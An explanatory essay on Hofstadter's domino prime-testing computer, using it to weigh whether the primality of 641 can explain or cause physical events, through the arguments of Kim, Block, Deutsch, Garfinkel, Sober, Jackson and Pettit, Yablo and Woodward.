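# Can an abstract property such as primality explain a physical event? Hofstadter's domino computer and higher-level explanation

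## What is the domino computer, and what did Hofstadter conclude from it?

The domino computer is a thought experiment about explanation that the American cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter described in his 2007 book *I Am a Strange Loop*, under the name "domino chainium". He imagined a large network of dominoes that tests whether a chosen number is prime (a whole number above 1 that is divisible only by 1 and itself). Knocking over the first domino starts the computation. When the network tests 641, many dominoes fall, but one particular domino stays upright throughout, and a bystander asks why. Hofstadter's preferred answer is "Because 641 is prime."

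The answer sounds right and tells a person more than a remark about the next domino would, but it is strange because primality has no weight or position. Philosophers disagree about whether the abstract fact really explains the physical one, the sentence is a convenient abbreviation for a long story about springs and gravity, or it is simply a mistake. The dispute extends well beyond dominoes, since biologists and economists explain events all the time without mentioning particles. Hofstadter himself wanted the example as preparation for a view of the brain.

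### How the machine works

Hofstadter's dominoes have springs, so they can fall more than once. After a neighbour knocks one over, it lies flat for a short "refractory" period (the neuroscience term for the pause before a nerve cell can fire again) and then flips back up. This lets a signal, meaning a travelling wave of falling dominoes, go round a closed loop repeatedly. A line can also fork, splitting one signal into two, and two lines can meet and jointly set off a third. Hofstadter says that the relative timing is essential but leaves out the rest of the engineering.

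The length of a row of dominoes represents the input number. To test 641, someone places exactly 641 dominoes end to end in a stretch of the network reserved for input. When the first domino of the network tips, the whole input row soon falls and sets off loops that test for divisibility by 2, by 3, and so on. If any loop finds a divisor, a signal runs down a line called the divisor stretch; otherwise, the dominoes in that line stay standing.

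Hofstadter doesn't say how a loop of dominoes would test for divisibility, but a simple design would do. Suppose the wave moves along the input row at a steady one domino per beat, so that a row of 641 takes 641 beats. At the same moment, a second wave starts around a loop that takes exactly 7 beats per lap. When the last input domino falls, the second wave is back at its starting point only if 7 divides the length of the row. With 641 dominoes, it has finished 91 laps and is 4 beats into the next. A junction that fires only when both waves reach it together would therefore set off the divisor stretch for multiples of 7, but not for 641.

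Real dominoes can do much of this. In *Implementation of Logical Operations on a Domino Substrate* (2009), O'Keefe treated a toppling domino as a 1 and the absence of toppling as a 0, and used them to build logic gates, devices that turn such inputs into an output by a fixed rule. Stevens later proved, in *Computing with Planar Toppling Domino Arrangements*, that straight lines and three-way forks are enough to compute any Boolean function (a rule that turns a fixed number of 0s and 1s into a single 0 or 1) on a flat floor without bridges. The constructions are bulky. One NAND gate, a type from which engineers can build all the others, takes 30 forks.

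People have also built domino computers. At the 2012 Manchester Science Festival, a team under the mathematician Matt Parker built one from about ten thousand dominoes. According to *The Domino Computer* (2012), an account by one of the builders, it could add any two three-bit numbers (0 to 7), but only once. The next day the team tried four-bit numbers, and the final run went wrong, partly because a signal leaked from one chain into another. A prime tester with spring-loaded pieces would be much harder to build than an adder, but it would require nothing that conflicts with what these builders achieved.

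Stevens also noticed a problem that affects the domino in the story. If a 0 is a signal that never comes, nobody can ever be sure that a line reads 0, because the signal might still be on its way. Stevens's solution, which he took from the mathematician John von Neumann, is to give every value two lines, one that falls for 0 and one that falls for 1. Hofstadter likewise suggests a second line for his machine, the "prime stretch", which topples once the machine has run out of potential divisors. Without it, an observer watching the upright divisor stretch could never be sure that the run was over.

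### Two runs, with 641 and with 649

The machine needs only nine loops to test 641 or 649, one for each prime up to 25 (2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17, 19 and 23). If a number *n* is the product of two smaller numbers *a* and *b*, with *a* no larger than *b*, then *a* × *a* is at most *n*. So any number with a divisor besides 1 and itself has one no larger than its square root, and the smallest such divisor is always prime. Since 25² is 625 and 26² is 676, the square roots of 641 and 649 both lie between 25 and 26.

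| Trial divisor | 641 leaves | 649 leaves |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 4 |
| 7 | 4 | 5 |
| 11 | 3 | 0 |
| 13 | 4 | 12 |
| 17 | 12 | 3 |
| 19 | 14 | 3 |
| 23 | 20 | 5 |

With 641 dominoes in the input row, every division leaves a remainder, so the divisor stretch stays standing. With 649, the divisions by 2, 3, 5 and 7 also leave remainders, but 649 is 11 × 59. The wave on the loop for 11 completes its fifty-ninth lap just as the last input domino falls, which triggers the junction and knocks down the divisor stretch.

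The same nine loops would work for any input from 24 to 840. They would fail at 841, which is 29², because no prime below 29 divides it and the machine would wrongly leave the divisor stretch standing. Hofstadter says that the user may choose any positive integer. To allow this, a network would have to generate new trial divisors as it ran and have room for an input row of any length. This limitation does not affect the argument about 641.

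### The observer's question

Hofstadter's observer, who does not know what the machine is for, watches the run with 641 for a while, points at one domino in the divisor stretch, and asks why it never falls. The fact to be explained, which philosophers call the *explanandum*, is that this domino stays up throughout the run. Hofstadter adds that he could equally have picked a domino in the prime stretch and asked why it did fall, so it doesn't matter that the explanandum is a non-event.

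Hofstadter considers two replies. One is that the domino never falls because its predecessor never falls. This is true, but the observer can then ask why the predecessor never falls. *Beyond World Models* (Gupta and Pruthi, 2025) uses the example to argue that tracking the states of objects falls short of understanding. It follows the chain back as far as it goes and concludes that the motions started by the first domino never include the fall of the one in question. That explanation covers the entire network but still comes close to repeating what the observer had already seen.

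The other reply is "Because 641 is prime." Hofstadter considers it just as correct and far more to the point, and he points out that it mentions nothing physical. The two replies belong to different *levels*. A level is a way of describing a system, with its own terms and regularities. At the level of single dominoes, each domino stands, falls and springs back, and it falls when a neighbour strikes it. One can also ignore the individual dominoes and describe the network as signals that branch, meet and circulate. The level of arithmetic includes only numbers and their divisors.

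Hofstadter's comparison is a little unfair. He rightly calls the reply about the predecessor "myopic to the point of silliness", but nobody who believes that physics explains the domino would stop at one neighbour. The serious alternative is a complete account of where all the dominoes stood, how fast they fell and when they sprang back. That account implies that the divisor stretch stays up, and it need not use the word "prime". Hofstadter says less about this alternative than one would like. He says that a person who ignores the overall pattern is "taking the long way around" and will understand the events only piece by piece.

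The rival explanation draws on a general doctrine, reductionism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Reduction* describes reducing one thing to another as bringing it back to something more basic, as when heat is reduced to the energy of moving molecules. The encyclopedia's *Reductionism in Biology* separates two projects, deducing one theory from another and explaining higher-level features by lower-level ones. The domino example concerns the second. A reductionist in this sense holds that a system's parts, and the laws that govern them, always give the most fundamental explanation of what the system does. A reductionist can therefore accept that telling the observer "641 is prime" is helpful, but deny that it is as fundamental an explanation as the physical one.

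### What Hofstadter claims

Hofstadter concludes that 641's primality is "the best explanation, perhaps even the only explanation" of why certain dominoes fell and others did not. "The only explanation" is hard to take literally, since he has just called the reply about the preceding domino correct. He more plausibly means that nothing else would give the observer any insight.

Hofstadter's chapter does not go as far as some discussions of the example. *Going loopy over consciousness*, a Physics World review of the book, calls the primality answer "most fundamental", which is a stronger claim than "best". The physicist David Deutsch has used the example to argue that abstractions are real.

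Hofstadter then asks whether the primality of 641 can play a causal role in a physical system. He says yes, because "the most efficient and most insight-affording explanation" of the machine's behaviour depends on the notion of primality. Many philosophers would want an argument for this step from what a good explanation needs to what causes what. In everyday speech a cause brings an event about, as a push topples a domino, and an idea can be indispensable for understanding an event without bringing it about. Efficiency also seems to depend partly on who is explaining, since a being that could take in every domino at a glance would not need a shortcut.

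Hofstadter says that the machine contains no extra force, physical or otherwise, and that the local laws "take care of everything on their own". In the same sentence he writes that the global arrangement of the dominoes determines what happens. These statements are compatible because the laws determine what a domino does when something strikes it, while the layout determines which dominoes get struck. The same dominoes under the same laws could add numbers if they were laid out differently. The layout is also a physical fact, so a reductionist can accept everything in Hofstadter's sentence.

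Hofstadter writes that considering 641's primality as a physical cause is analogous to considering the temperature of a gas as one. In a car engine, a spark plug fires, the gas in the cylinder heats up, its pressure rises, and the gas pushes the piston outwards. Engineers readily say that the heating caused the movement. They don't need to work out the paths of some 10²³ molecules, because the molecules could have moved in countless other ways and the piston would still have moved outwards.

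Hofstadter generalises the point with coins. If you toss a coin a million times, the number of heads will almost certainly be within one percent of 500,000, whether you use pennies or quarters, on Earth or on Mars. The individual tosses are wholly responsible for the total, but their details are irrelevant to it. Hofstadter admits that this sounds nearly paradoxical but considers it an everyday truism. He thinks the same is true of the individual dominoes and the result of the primality test.

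Hofstadter uses the dominoes to answer a question he borrowed from the brain scientist Roger Sperry, who had written that the problem of mind and brain "comes down to the issue of who pushes whom around" among the causal forces inside the skull. Closer To Truth's *Sperry's Mentalist Paradigm* classifies that remark as an example of "downward causation", the idea that a whole can act on its own parts. Sperry thought that ideas are near the top of the brain's chain of command and are as causally real as molecules or nerve impulses. Hofstadter asks what shoves what among the dominoes, then asks the same about neurons and a table of colliding marbles. He concludes that the answer depends on the level one chooses to look at, and that at one level one may legitimately say that the primality of 641 shoves dominoes about.

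Readers have taken this in a stronger and a weaker sense. Maden (2025), in *Do Neurons Push Thoughts Around?*, an introduction to the argument for general readers, takes the stronger view that Hofstadter believes "causal force and explanatory power travel downwards" from patterns to parts. Hofstadter's talk of shoving supports this reading. But in the chapter before the dominoes, he recalls reconciling large-scale causes with physics by thinking of them as "merely ways of describing complex patterns engendered by basic physical forces", which a reductionist could accept. Later he imagines a physicist who dismisses large-scale things as convenient shorthands, and his main reply is that without them the world would become incomprehensible to us. That is a good reason to keep using the shorthands, but it does not prove that they are anything more. Although Hofstadter plainly enjoyed the stronger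 reading, the weaker one fits more of what he wrote.

### Two claims in one answer

"Because 641 is prime" leaves most of the explanation unspoken. Spelled out, the reasoning needs these premises:

1. Someone put 641 dominoes in the input stretch.
2. The layout of the network is such that the divisor stretch falls if, and only if, the number of input dominoes has a divisor other than 1 and itself.
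3. The run went as the builder intended: no spring jammed, and no signal leaked from one line into another.
4. 641 is prime.

These premises together imply that the domino in the divisor stretch stays up. Premise 4 by itself implies nothing about any domino. It also differs from the other premises, each of which could have been false. Someone might have miscounted the row, or the builder might have made an adder, but no accident in the workshop could have given 641 a divisor.

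The short answer therefore combines two claims that the philosophical debate has to keep separate. The *arithmetical claim*, that 641 is prime, is true whatever the physical world is like. According to PrimePages' *641*, Leonhard Euler found in 1732 that 641 divides 2³² + 1, which is also true regardless of any apparatus. The *contingent claim*, that the number of dominoes put in was prime, is about what happened on one occasion, and would have been false if someone had put in 649.

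The two claims are easy to confuse because "the number of dominoes put in" refers, in this run, to 641. In a different run the phrase would refer to a different number, and the contingent claim is about whichever number that is. If 643 dominoes were put in, for example, the divisor stretch would also stay standing, because 643 is prime too. The contingent claim would then be true of that run as well, although 641 has nothing to do with it.

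Hofstadter's wording moves between the two claims. When he explains how the machine works, he speaks of the input, which may or may not have a divisor, and this fits the contingent claim. When he asks what plays a causal role, he speaks of "the primality of 641", which is a matter of arithmetic. The comparison with the gas suits only the contingent claim. A gas could have had a different temperature, and when a spark raises its temperature, the piston moves as a result. Similarly, the number of dominoes in the input row was prime because of somebody's choice and might not have been, whereas 641 has always been prime and always will be.

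The difference becomes clear in an experiment. Adding eight dominoes to the row makes the contingent claim false, and the divisor stretch falls. But nobody would know which domino to move to see what the machine would have done if 641 had not been prime.

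## Do the falling dominoes already explain everything?

Jaegwon Kim, a Korean-American philosopher of mind, gave reductionists their most influential argument for answering yes. He directed his *exclusion argument* at philosophers who hold that mental states depend on the brain without being identical to anything in it. Its structure doesn't depend on anything specific to minds, so it applies to the dominoes with little change.

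The argument is easier to follow with the prime stretch, the line of dominoes that topples once the machine runs out of divisors, because what needs explaining there is an event. Suppose someone turns the contingent claim into a causal one, saying that the input row had a prime number of dominoes and that this caused the last domino of the prime stretch to fall. The reductionist answers with three premises.

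One is causal closure, the principle that every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause, one that can bring the event about by itself. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and the Causal Exclusion Problem* traces its support to conservation laws and to neuroscience's success in finding the nerve processes behind behaviour. The principle hardly needs defending for the dominoes, because Hofstadter accepts it. The layout and the first push are enough to cause every fall.

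Another premise, distinctness, is that having a prime number of dominoes is not the same property as having this particular physical arrangement. A row of 643 dominoes also has a prime number, and so would a row of 641 heavier ones. Philosophers use the term multiple realisation for cases like this, where systems with different physical make-up share a higher-level property.

The last premise rules out systematic overdetermination. An event occasionally has two sufficient causes at once, as when lightning strikes a house just as a dropped match sets fire to it. Kim allows such coincidences, but they could not plausibly occur every time the machine runs. Since the physical arrangement is already a sufficient cause of the domino's fall, the primeness of the row is not a cause of it.

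A defender of primality might fall back on the weaker claim that the prime input causes only the *verdict* "prime", while physical causes topple the dominoes. But according to Kim's argument, as Block (2003) sets it out in *Do Causal Powers Drain Away?*, a higher-level cause can produce a higher-level effect only by producing the physical state on which that effect depends. The machine's verdict consists in a domino's falling, so anything that causes the verdict has to topple that domino, which the layout has already done.

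Kim's argument also applies to the upright domino in the divisor stretch, whose physical causes are the floor, friction and the lack of a push from its neighbour. The fact that 641 is prime is not even a candidate for the causal role that the argument denies to the row's primeness, because it is not a property of the row and did not happen at any time.

### Does the argument prove too much?

Ned Block, a philosopher at New York University, thinks the exclusion argument threatens causes at every level above fundamental physics. Thoughts depend on nerve cells, nerve cells on molecules, and molecules on atoms. If a sufficient cause at one level always rules out the cause above it, then molecules rule out nerve cells as causes, atoms rule out molecules, and so on until only fundamental physics causes anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* likewise notes that exclusion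 threatens every property that physical systems can realise in more than one way.

This is awkward for a reductionist who wants to explain the run domino by domino. A domino is itself a large-scale object, and its fall could happen through countless different motions of its molecules. By the reasoning that disqualified primality, one domino's fall does not cause the next one's, because the molecules do all the causing. "Its neighbour knocked it over" is then as mistaken an explanation as "641 is prime".

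Block adds that physicists have not established that matter has a smallest level. If there is none, the exclusion principle implies that every cause loses its power to something below it, so nothing causes anything. He imagines a tobacco company's lawyer arguing that, because the physics is unsettled, it is an open question whether cancer ever kills anyone. No court should accept this argument, so Block concludes that the exclusion principle is false and that sufficient causes at different levels don't compete. He suspects they seem to compete because of a metaphor that treats causing as a fixed amount of work, so that whatever one cause does leaves less for the other.

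The first of Kim's two main answers was that a property belongs to the level of the thing that has it. Socrates's pain and the state of his brain are both properties of Socrates, so they can compete as causes, but the properties of a single molecule belong to something much smaller and don't compete with his pain. Large things can therefore keep powers that their parts lack. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a ten-kilogram table, which tips a scale to ten kilograms, though neither its six-kilogram top nor its four-kilogram pedestal could do so alone. Critics reply that the top and the pedestal do this together, and that the table adds no further weight, since the scale does not read twenty. Block's own objection is that Socrates as a whole also has particle-level properties, and these could still deprive his mental properties of their power.

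Kim's better answer relies on identity. Being water just is being H₂O, so water and H₂O are not two competing causes. He calls a property *micro-based* if it consists in having certain parts with certain properties in a certain arrangement, and he holds that such properties are identical with the arrangements. If identities like this hold at every level, causal power does not drain downward, whether or not there is a bottom level. Kim returned to the matter in *Blocking Causal Drainage and Other Maintenance Chores with Mental Causation*, mainly to answer Block.

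Being a row of 641 dominoes laid end to end is a good example of a micro-based property. A wave takes 641 beats to travel along the row, and Kim can agree that the row's length has effects further along. Having a prime number of dominoes, however, means having 29, or 31, or 37, and so on, and Kim regards such either-or properties as properties in name only. He would say that a length of 641 topples the prime stretch in one run, a length of 643 topples it in another, and no further property causes the fall in both.

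Block objects that Kim has given no good reason for splitting properties up in this way. Diamond and glass have very different molecular structures, but while they stay rigid they obey the same laws of motion, and rigidity seems to play the same causal role in both. This argument is persuasive for rigidity but weaker for primality, because no law of nature involves prime numbers of dominoes, and the regularity holds only inside a machine built for the purpose. So the exclusion argument looks doubtful as a general theory of causes, but its failure would not by itself show that primality is a cause.

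The answer depends largely on what it means for one thing to cause another. According to Corry's *Emerging from the Causal Drain* (2013), the most prominent objection to Kim is that his argument does not apply to some notions of causation, including one that requires only that the effect would not have happened without the cause. Kim needs a stronger notion, on which causes produce their effects.

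### Deutsch's three replies

David Deutsch, who wrote the Physics World review, saw "no escape" from Hofstadter's argument and complained that Hofstadter later abandoned it by accepting that physical law alone determines what a brain does. In chapter 5 of *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), Deutsch gives three replies to the reductionist objection that an abstraction cannot push a domino.

He begins by pointing out that the laws of physics can't push anything either. They are explanations and predictions, and a law of motion has no more weight or position than a prime number does. This is a fair reply to anyone who says that physical law moves the dominoes and arithmetic doesn't. It doesn't answer Kim, whose premises are about physical events, because each domino is toppled by the one next to it. But it does show that if being abstract disqualified a thing from appearing in an explanation,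 physicists would have to leave out their laws.

Deutsch then argues that the reductionist's reasoning would also prevent one atom from pushing another. The initial state of the universe and the laws of motion already determined where every atom would be, leaving nothing for a neighbouring atom to cause. Block reaches a similar conclusion, although in his argument the causal work passes to smaller things rather than to earlier times. Kim can answer that his principle forbids two sufficient causes *at the same time* but explicitly allows chains. The early universe moves the second atom by way of the first, just as the push on the first domino topples the hundredth by way of the ninety-nine before it. Primality is not a link in any such chain. Deutsch's argument therefore works only against the looser idea that whatever the past has already determined needs no further cause.

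The remaining reply is that the fundamental laws of motion contain no causes. Given the complete state of a system at one moment, they fix its earlier states as well as its later ones. A film of two billiard balls colliding looks normal in reverse, and the equations don't mark one motion as the cause and the other as the effect. On Deutsch's view, causation is itself a higher-level idea, so a reductionist can't claim that real causes exist only at the lowest level.

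This reply is the best of the three. A reductionist could respond by giving up the word "cause" and saying only that the microscopic state, with the laws, is sufficient for everything that happens. But that kind of sufficiency rules out very little. The complete microscopic state of the room an hour after the run is also sufficient for what the dominoes did during it, and nobody infers from this that the first push had no effect. To show that the microscopic state is the only thing that matters, Kim needs causes with a direction, which are obvious among falling dominoes but hard to find among particles. Even so, the reply only places causation at the level of things like dominoes, and it doesn't follow that prime numbers can be causes too.

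### Which question did the bystander ask?

Whether the dominoes do all the causing is a separate question from whether they *explain* everything. Abbott (2007), in *Reductionism, emergence, and levels of abstractions*, argues that reductionists are right about causes but wrong about explanation. His example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on or off according to how many of their neighbours are on. Some patterns, called gliders, seem to crawl across the grid. Abbott says that gliders do nothing, because only the rules for single cells "turn the causal crank". But people can arrange such patterns into a general-purpose computer, and it has been proved that no method can tell, for every possible computer program, whether it will ever halt. It follows that no method can tell, for every starting grid, whether it will settle down. That is a fact about the cells, but nobody could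 state the reason for it by talking only about single cells.

Kim also held that one event cannot have two explanations that are both complete and independent of each other. This principle does not rule out the explanation by primality. "641 is prime" is independent of the dominoes, but it is far from a complete explanation without the layout and the input. The contingent claim is not independent, because the number of dominoes in the row depends on the dominoes.

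What the history of the run explains depends on the question. Alan Garfinkel argued in *Forms of Explanation* (1981) that when we ask why something happened, we always mean why it happened *rather than* some unstated alternative. In his example, a prison priest asked the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robbed banks, and Sutton replied that he did it because that was where the money was. The priest wanted to know why Sutton robbed banks rather than living honestly, but Sutton explained why he robbed banks rather than other places.

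*Should Explanations Omit the Details?* (Bradley 2018) examines at length Garfinkel's more theoretical example, in which a fox eats a rabbit. One could explain the rabbit's death by saying that there were many foxes about, or that the rabbit passed within reach of a particular fox. Garfinkel held that the second, more detailed explanation shows only why this fox, rather than another, ate the rabbit. It does not explain why the rabbit was eaten rather than left alive, because with so many foxes about, another would probably have caught it.

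"Why is that domino standing?" can mean at least three things. If the bystander is asking why it stayed up on this run rather than falling, a domino-by-domino history is a good answer. It covers every signal that might have reached the divisor stretch and where each one went instead, and it leaves out nothing about this run.

The bystander may instead want to know why the domino stays up for 641 whatever the timing and layout. The divisor stretch would still stand if the builder used slower dominoes, put the loops in a different order, or tested the divisors one after another instead of all at once, provided the machine still tested primes correctly. The history of one run cannot explain this, because its distances and times would be different in the other runs. A reductionist could write a separate history for each design, but the fact that they all end the same way would look like a coincidence.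 In every run, the machine looked for a divisor of 641 and there was none to find.

The history of one run cannot explain why the domino stays up for 641 but falls for 649, but comparing the histories of both runs explains much of it. When the last input domino falls, the wave on the loop for 11 has finished a whole number of laps with 649, but is three beats into a new lap with 641. The comparison shows precisely where the runs diverge. It also comes very close to arithmetic, since "finished a whole number of laps" is a way of saying that 11 divides 649.

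Bradley thinks that Garfinkel was unfair to detailed explanations. Garfinkel left out nearly all the detail, keeping one fox out of hundreds, and then chose a contrast that suited the crude answer. The positions of all two hundred foxes, contrasted with a wood that has only nine, do explain why the rabbit was eaten. Similarly, the exact arrangement with 641 dominoes, *rather than* the exact arrangement with 649, explains why the divisor stretch stood rather than fell. Bradley is right, and the point keeps us from overreacting by denying that the details have causal power. *Contrastive mental causation* warns that they may seem to lose it if higher-level properties count as causes because the physical details don't matter. That paper also uses contrasts to let both be causes.

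Bradley's own theory, however, ends up with arithmetic in the explanation, although it was designed to defend detail. He divides an explanation into a *base*, which describes the circumstances, and a *link*, a conditional that connects them to the outcome. The base should be as detailed as possible, but the link should be as general as possible. If Bob's cough annoyed a conductor whom any cough would have annoyed, the best explanation has the base "Bob coughed" and the link "if someone coughs, the conductor is annoyed". For the dominoes, the base would give the position of every piece, and a good link would be "if the row has a prime number of dominoes, the divisor stretch stays up". For the machine with only nine loops, the condition "if none of the nine primes divides the number" would be better still, since it also covers 841, which that machine wrongly identifies as prime.

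### The peg and the hole

Hilary Putnam, an American philosopher, had used a simpler example in 1975 to argue that the detailed explanation is bad, not just longer. As Sober (1999) describes it in *The Multiple Realizability Argument against Reductionism*, a board has a round hole one inch across and a square hole with one-inch sides. A cubical peg with sides of 15/16 of an inch goes through the square hole but not the round one. Putnam explains this by the sizes and shapes. He thought that a description of every particle in the peg and the board would be either no explanation or a "terrible" one, because it buries the relevant facts among irrelevant ones. He held that more general explanations are objectively better, and he approved of Garfinkel's remark that a good explanation is "invariant under small perturbations of the assumptions".

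The diagonal of a square is √2 times its side, so the peg measures about 1.33 inches from corner to corner, too wide for a one-inch round hole. The explanation combines measurements, which could have been different, with a necessary truth of geometry, much as the domino explanation combines the size of the row with a fact about 641.

Elliott Sober, a philosopher of science at Wisconsin, denies that Putnam's preference is objective. He distinguishes between "explaining too much and not explaining at all". Someone who says the peg got stuck because it was green is wrong, since colour has nothing to do with it. Someone who lists the particles is not wrong, but gives more detail than Putnam wanted. The general account covers many pegs, while the particle account explains one more deeply. Scientists want both kinds of account, he argues, and which one a person prefers on a given occasion is a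 matter of taste.

Sober supports this with the case of smoking. Suppose half of all smokers inhale an ingredient that gives them a 20 percent chance of lung cancer, and the other half inhale one that gives them a 10 percent chance. Explaining a woman's cancer by saying "she smoked" gives it a probability of 15 percent, the average of the two, whereas naming the ingredient she inhaled gives the right figure for her. It would be perverse to call the detailed explanation terrible, and cancer researchers are right to look for it.

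Sober is right about Putnam's verdict, but the smoking case differs from the dominoes in a crucial way. The ingredient matters because it changes the probability of cancer. Once we know that 641 dominoes went into a working tester, further facts about their weights and positions don't change the result. Those facts do matter to other questions, such as how long the run took or why a machine failed. Block (1996), in *Anti-Reductionism Slaps Back*, observes that explaining a computer error by the program covers every computer that runs it, but misses errors due to vibration, which the hardware explanation covers. Similarly, no theorem would have helped the builders at the Manchester festival when a signal leaked between chains, because they needed to know about individual dominoes.

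Sober distinguishes two things a reductionist might believe: that physics can explain every particular event that a higher-level science explains, and that it can explain every higher-level law. Nothing discussed so far undermines the first belief. The physical history explains why the domino stood on that occasion, and it leaves no gap for primality to fill.

The second belief is harder to defend in purely physical terms. The nine-loop machine works for the 817 inputs from 24 to 840, and in 137 of those runs the divisor stretch stays up. A complete physical history of all 817 runs would show which ones. Sober argues that a long list of physical cases can explain a higher-level law, and that philosophers have been too reluctant to accept explanations with many "or"s in them. But this list would not explain why the 137 numbers are exactly the primes in that range. To explain that, the reductionist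 has to add that each loop fires only when its number divides the input, and that nine trial divisors are enough for every number in the range. The first addition describes the layout, and the second is a theorem. Reductionists are entitled to use the theorem, since physicists use mathematics all the time, but then the fact that 641 is prime is part of their explanation and not an alternative to it.

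## How can primality matter if it pushes nothing?

In 1990 the philosophers Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit described how a property can explain an event without helping to produce it. In their example, water boils in a sealed glass flask and the flask cracks because a molecule hit the glass hard enough to break a bond. The water's temperature didn't break the bond, but at that temperature some molecule was almost certain to break some bond. Jackson and Pettit said that the temperature *programs for* the crack, much as software ensures that suitable electronic events happen without itself moving electrons. They called this kind of explanation a *program explanation*.

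The dominoes fit the pattern well. If the input row has a prime number of dominoes, some signal will topple the prime stretch, regardless of the order of the loops or the speed of the waves. Primality also ensures that nothing topples the divisor stretch, because no loop's wave will be back at its starting point when the last input domino falls. A program explanation gives less detail about the actual run than a domino-by-domino history, but it also covers runs that could have happened instead.

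Jaegwon Kim, whose exclusion argument implies that primality causes nothing, thought this proposal supported his view. In his view, if a property only ensures that a cause is present, and that cause produces the whole effect, then the property has no effects, and mentioning it only gives us information about the real causes. Jackson and Pettit can accept most of that, because they claimed that such properties are relevant, not that they produce anything, and the bystander who asked about the domino wanted information.

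Bliss and Fernandez (2010) make a narrower objection in *Program explanation and higher-order properties*. They argue that program explanation works for higher-level properties but not for higher-order ones. Usually, a higher-level property is defined as one that belongs to a whole and not to its parts, such as the length of the row of dominoes, and a higher-order property as the property of having some other property that meets a condition. Having a prime number of dominoes looks higher-order, since it consists in having some length that is prime. If they are right, program explanation suits "there were 641 dominoes" better than "there was a prime number of them".

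The "ensures" condition also lets in irrelevant details. A row of exactly 641 green dominoes ensures that the divisor stretch stays up too, but the color doesn't help explain why. An account of relevance needs a way to exclude such details.

### Neither too specific nor too general

Stephen Yablo, a philosopher at MIT, supplied one in 1992, using the example of a pigeon called Sophie. Her trainer has taught her to peck at red things and nothing else. She sees a scarlet target and pecks. The scarlet colour was enough to make her peck, but she would also have pecked at crimson, so "because it was scarlet" is too specific. "Because it was coloured" is too general, since she ignores green. "Because it was red" is *proportional* to the effect, meaning that it includes what was needed and no more.

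Yablo's *Superproportionality and Mind-Body Relations* makes this precise with the idea of *screening off*. One candidate cause screens off another if the effect would still have happened had the first occurred without the second. Redness screens off scarletness, because a red target of another shade would have had the same effect. On Yablo's principle, a cause must screen off any more detailed condition that contains it, and must not be screened off by any less detailed condition it contains.

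A small model makes the comparison with the dominoes exact. *N* is the number of dominoes in the input row, and *P* is whether that number is prime. *M* is the micro-detail (the position, weight and spring of every piece), and *D* is whether the divisor stretch falls. *M* determines *N*, since anyone who knew where every domino stood could count the row, and *N* determines *P*.

| *N* | *P* | Loops that find a divisor | *D* |
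|---|---|---|---|
| 641 | prime | none | stands |
| 643 | prime | none | stands |
| 649 | not prime | 11 | falls |
| 650 | not prime | 2, 5, 13 | falls |

"Because there were 641" is too specific, like "because it was scarlet", since 643 would have had the same effect. "Because there was an odd number" is too general, since 649 is odd but not prime. "Because there was a prime number" fits the effect exactly. If all 817 lengths that the machine can handle are equally likely, learning *N* gives about 9.67 bits of information (one bit is the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question), but only 0.65 of a bit is relevant to *D*. Learning *P* gives only that 0.65 of a bit.

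Red, though, is a band of neighbouring shades, whereas the prime lengths are scattered along the number line, and Kim dismissed such scattered collections as properties in name only. Yablo has a reply of sorts, taken from the philosopher W. V. Quine. A cat jumps onto a roof because it wants to get there. Countless states of its brain would count as wanting to be on that roof, and Quine doubted that any manageable anatomical description could pick them out, but we can group them by mentioning the roof. Similarly, 29, 31, 37 and so on up to 839 look like an arbitrary list of lengths until someone says that they are prime.

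A reductionist could answer that the prime runs do have something physical in common, since in each of them no loop's wave was back at its starting point when the last input domino fell. This fact screens off *P*, because the divisor stretch would still have stood if the waves had missed one another for some other reason. But the waves miss one another after the row is laid, and the length of the row affects the result by making them miss. Yablo warns against requiring a cause to screen off every rival, which he calls *superproportionality*. Bertrand Russell had argued that whatever happens between a cause and its effect makes the cause superfluous, and Yablo thinks this argument shows only that the requirement is absurd. If causes had to meet it, the first push would not have toppled the hundredth domino, because the ninety-ninth was already falling.

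### What happens when someone changes the row

The American philosopher James Woodward defends *interventionism*, the view that X causes Y in given circumstances if some intervention that changed the value of X would change Y. An intervention is an outside change to X that affects Y only through X. Researchers now apply the same idea to the inner workings of neural networks.

Changing *N* from 641 to 643 does not change *D*, but changing it to 649 makes the divisor stretch fall. One change in *N* that changes *D* is enough to make *N* a cause of *D*. That verdict does not depend on proportionality, and it should not. Woodward's *Explanatory autonomy* (2018) discusses an objection by Lawrence Shapiro and Elliott Sober, who imagine a quantity Y that equals 6 when X is 3 and also when X is 22. It would be silly to deny that X's being 3 made Y equal 6 just because 22 would have done so too, and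 equally silly to deny that putting in 641 dominoes kept the divisor stretch standing just because 643 would also have kept it standing.

Woodward concludes that disproportionate causal claims can be true but incomplete. "Because there were 641", for example, omits 643, 647 and the other primes. The more of the pattern a claim displays, the better it explains, so proportionality is a matter of degree. Little is known about whether ordinary people judge this way. *Proportionality* (2021), a blog post about Woodward's work, identifies only one set of experiments, by Lien and Cheng in 2000, which showed a strong preference for proportional causes.

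His main idea for defending higher-level explanations is *conditional irrelevance*. Some detailed variables are irrelevant to an effect, conditional on a coarser variable, if three things hold:

1. Interventions on the coarser variable can change the effect.
2. Interventions on the detailed variables can change it too.
3. Once the coarser variable has a fixed value, no intervention on the detailed variables that respects that value changes the effect.

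The dominoes meet all three conditions. Changing *P* changes *D*. Some changes to *N* and *M*, such as adding eight dominoes to a row of 641, also change *D*. But if *P* stays "prime", *D* is the same whether the row has 641 dominoes or 643, and whether they are light or heavy. The divisor stretch also still falls if the row goes from 649 dominoes to 650, since *P* stays "not prime".

This holds only as long as the machine works. "Works" has to mean something a mechanic could check without knowing what the machine is for: the builder's layout is in place, each piece falls when struck and springs back on time, and no signal leaks. If it meant "gives the right answer about primes", the irrelevance of *N* and *M* would be true by definition. With the mechanic's definition, it is a substantial fact, partly about the dominoes and partly about numbers, that a working machine sorts rows into prime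 and composite.

Woodward expects irrelevance to have exceptions. It may hold for almost all micro-states, or only within a certain range. The nine-loop machine gives the wrong answer for 841, so *P* does not make *N* irrelevant for rows of every length. *Autonomy generalised*, which builds on Woodward's proposal, allows for partial autonomy, where some lower-level details matter, such as a stuck spring, and others don't, such as a coat of paint.

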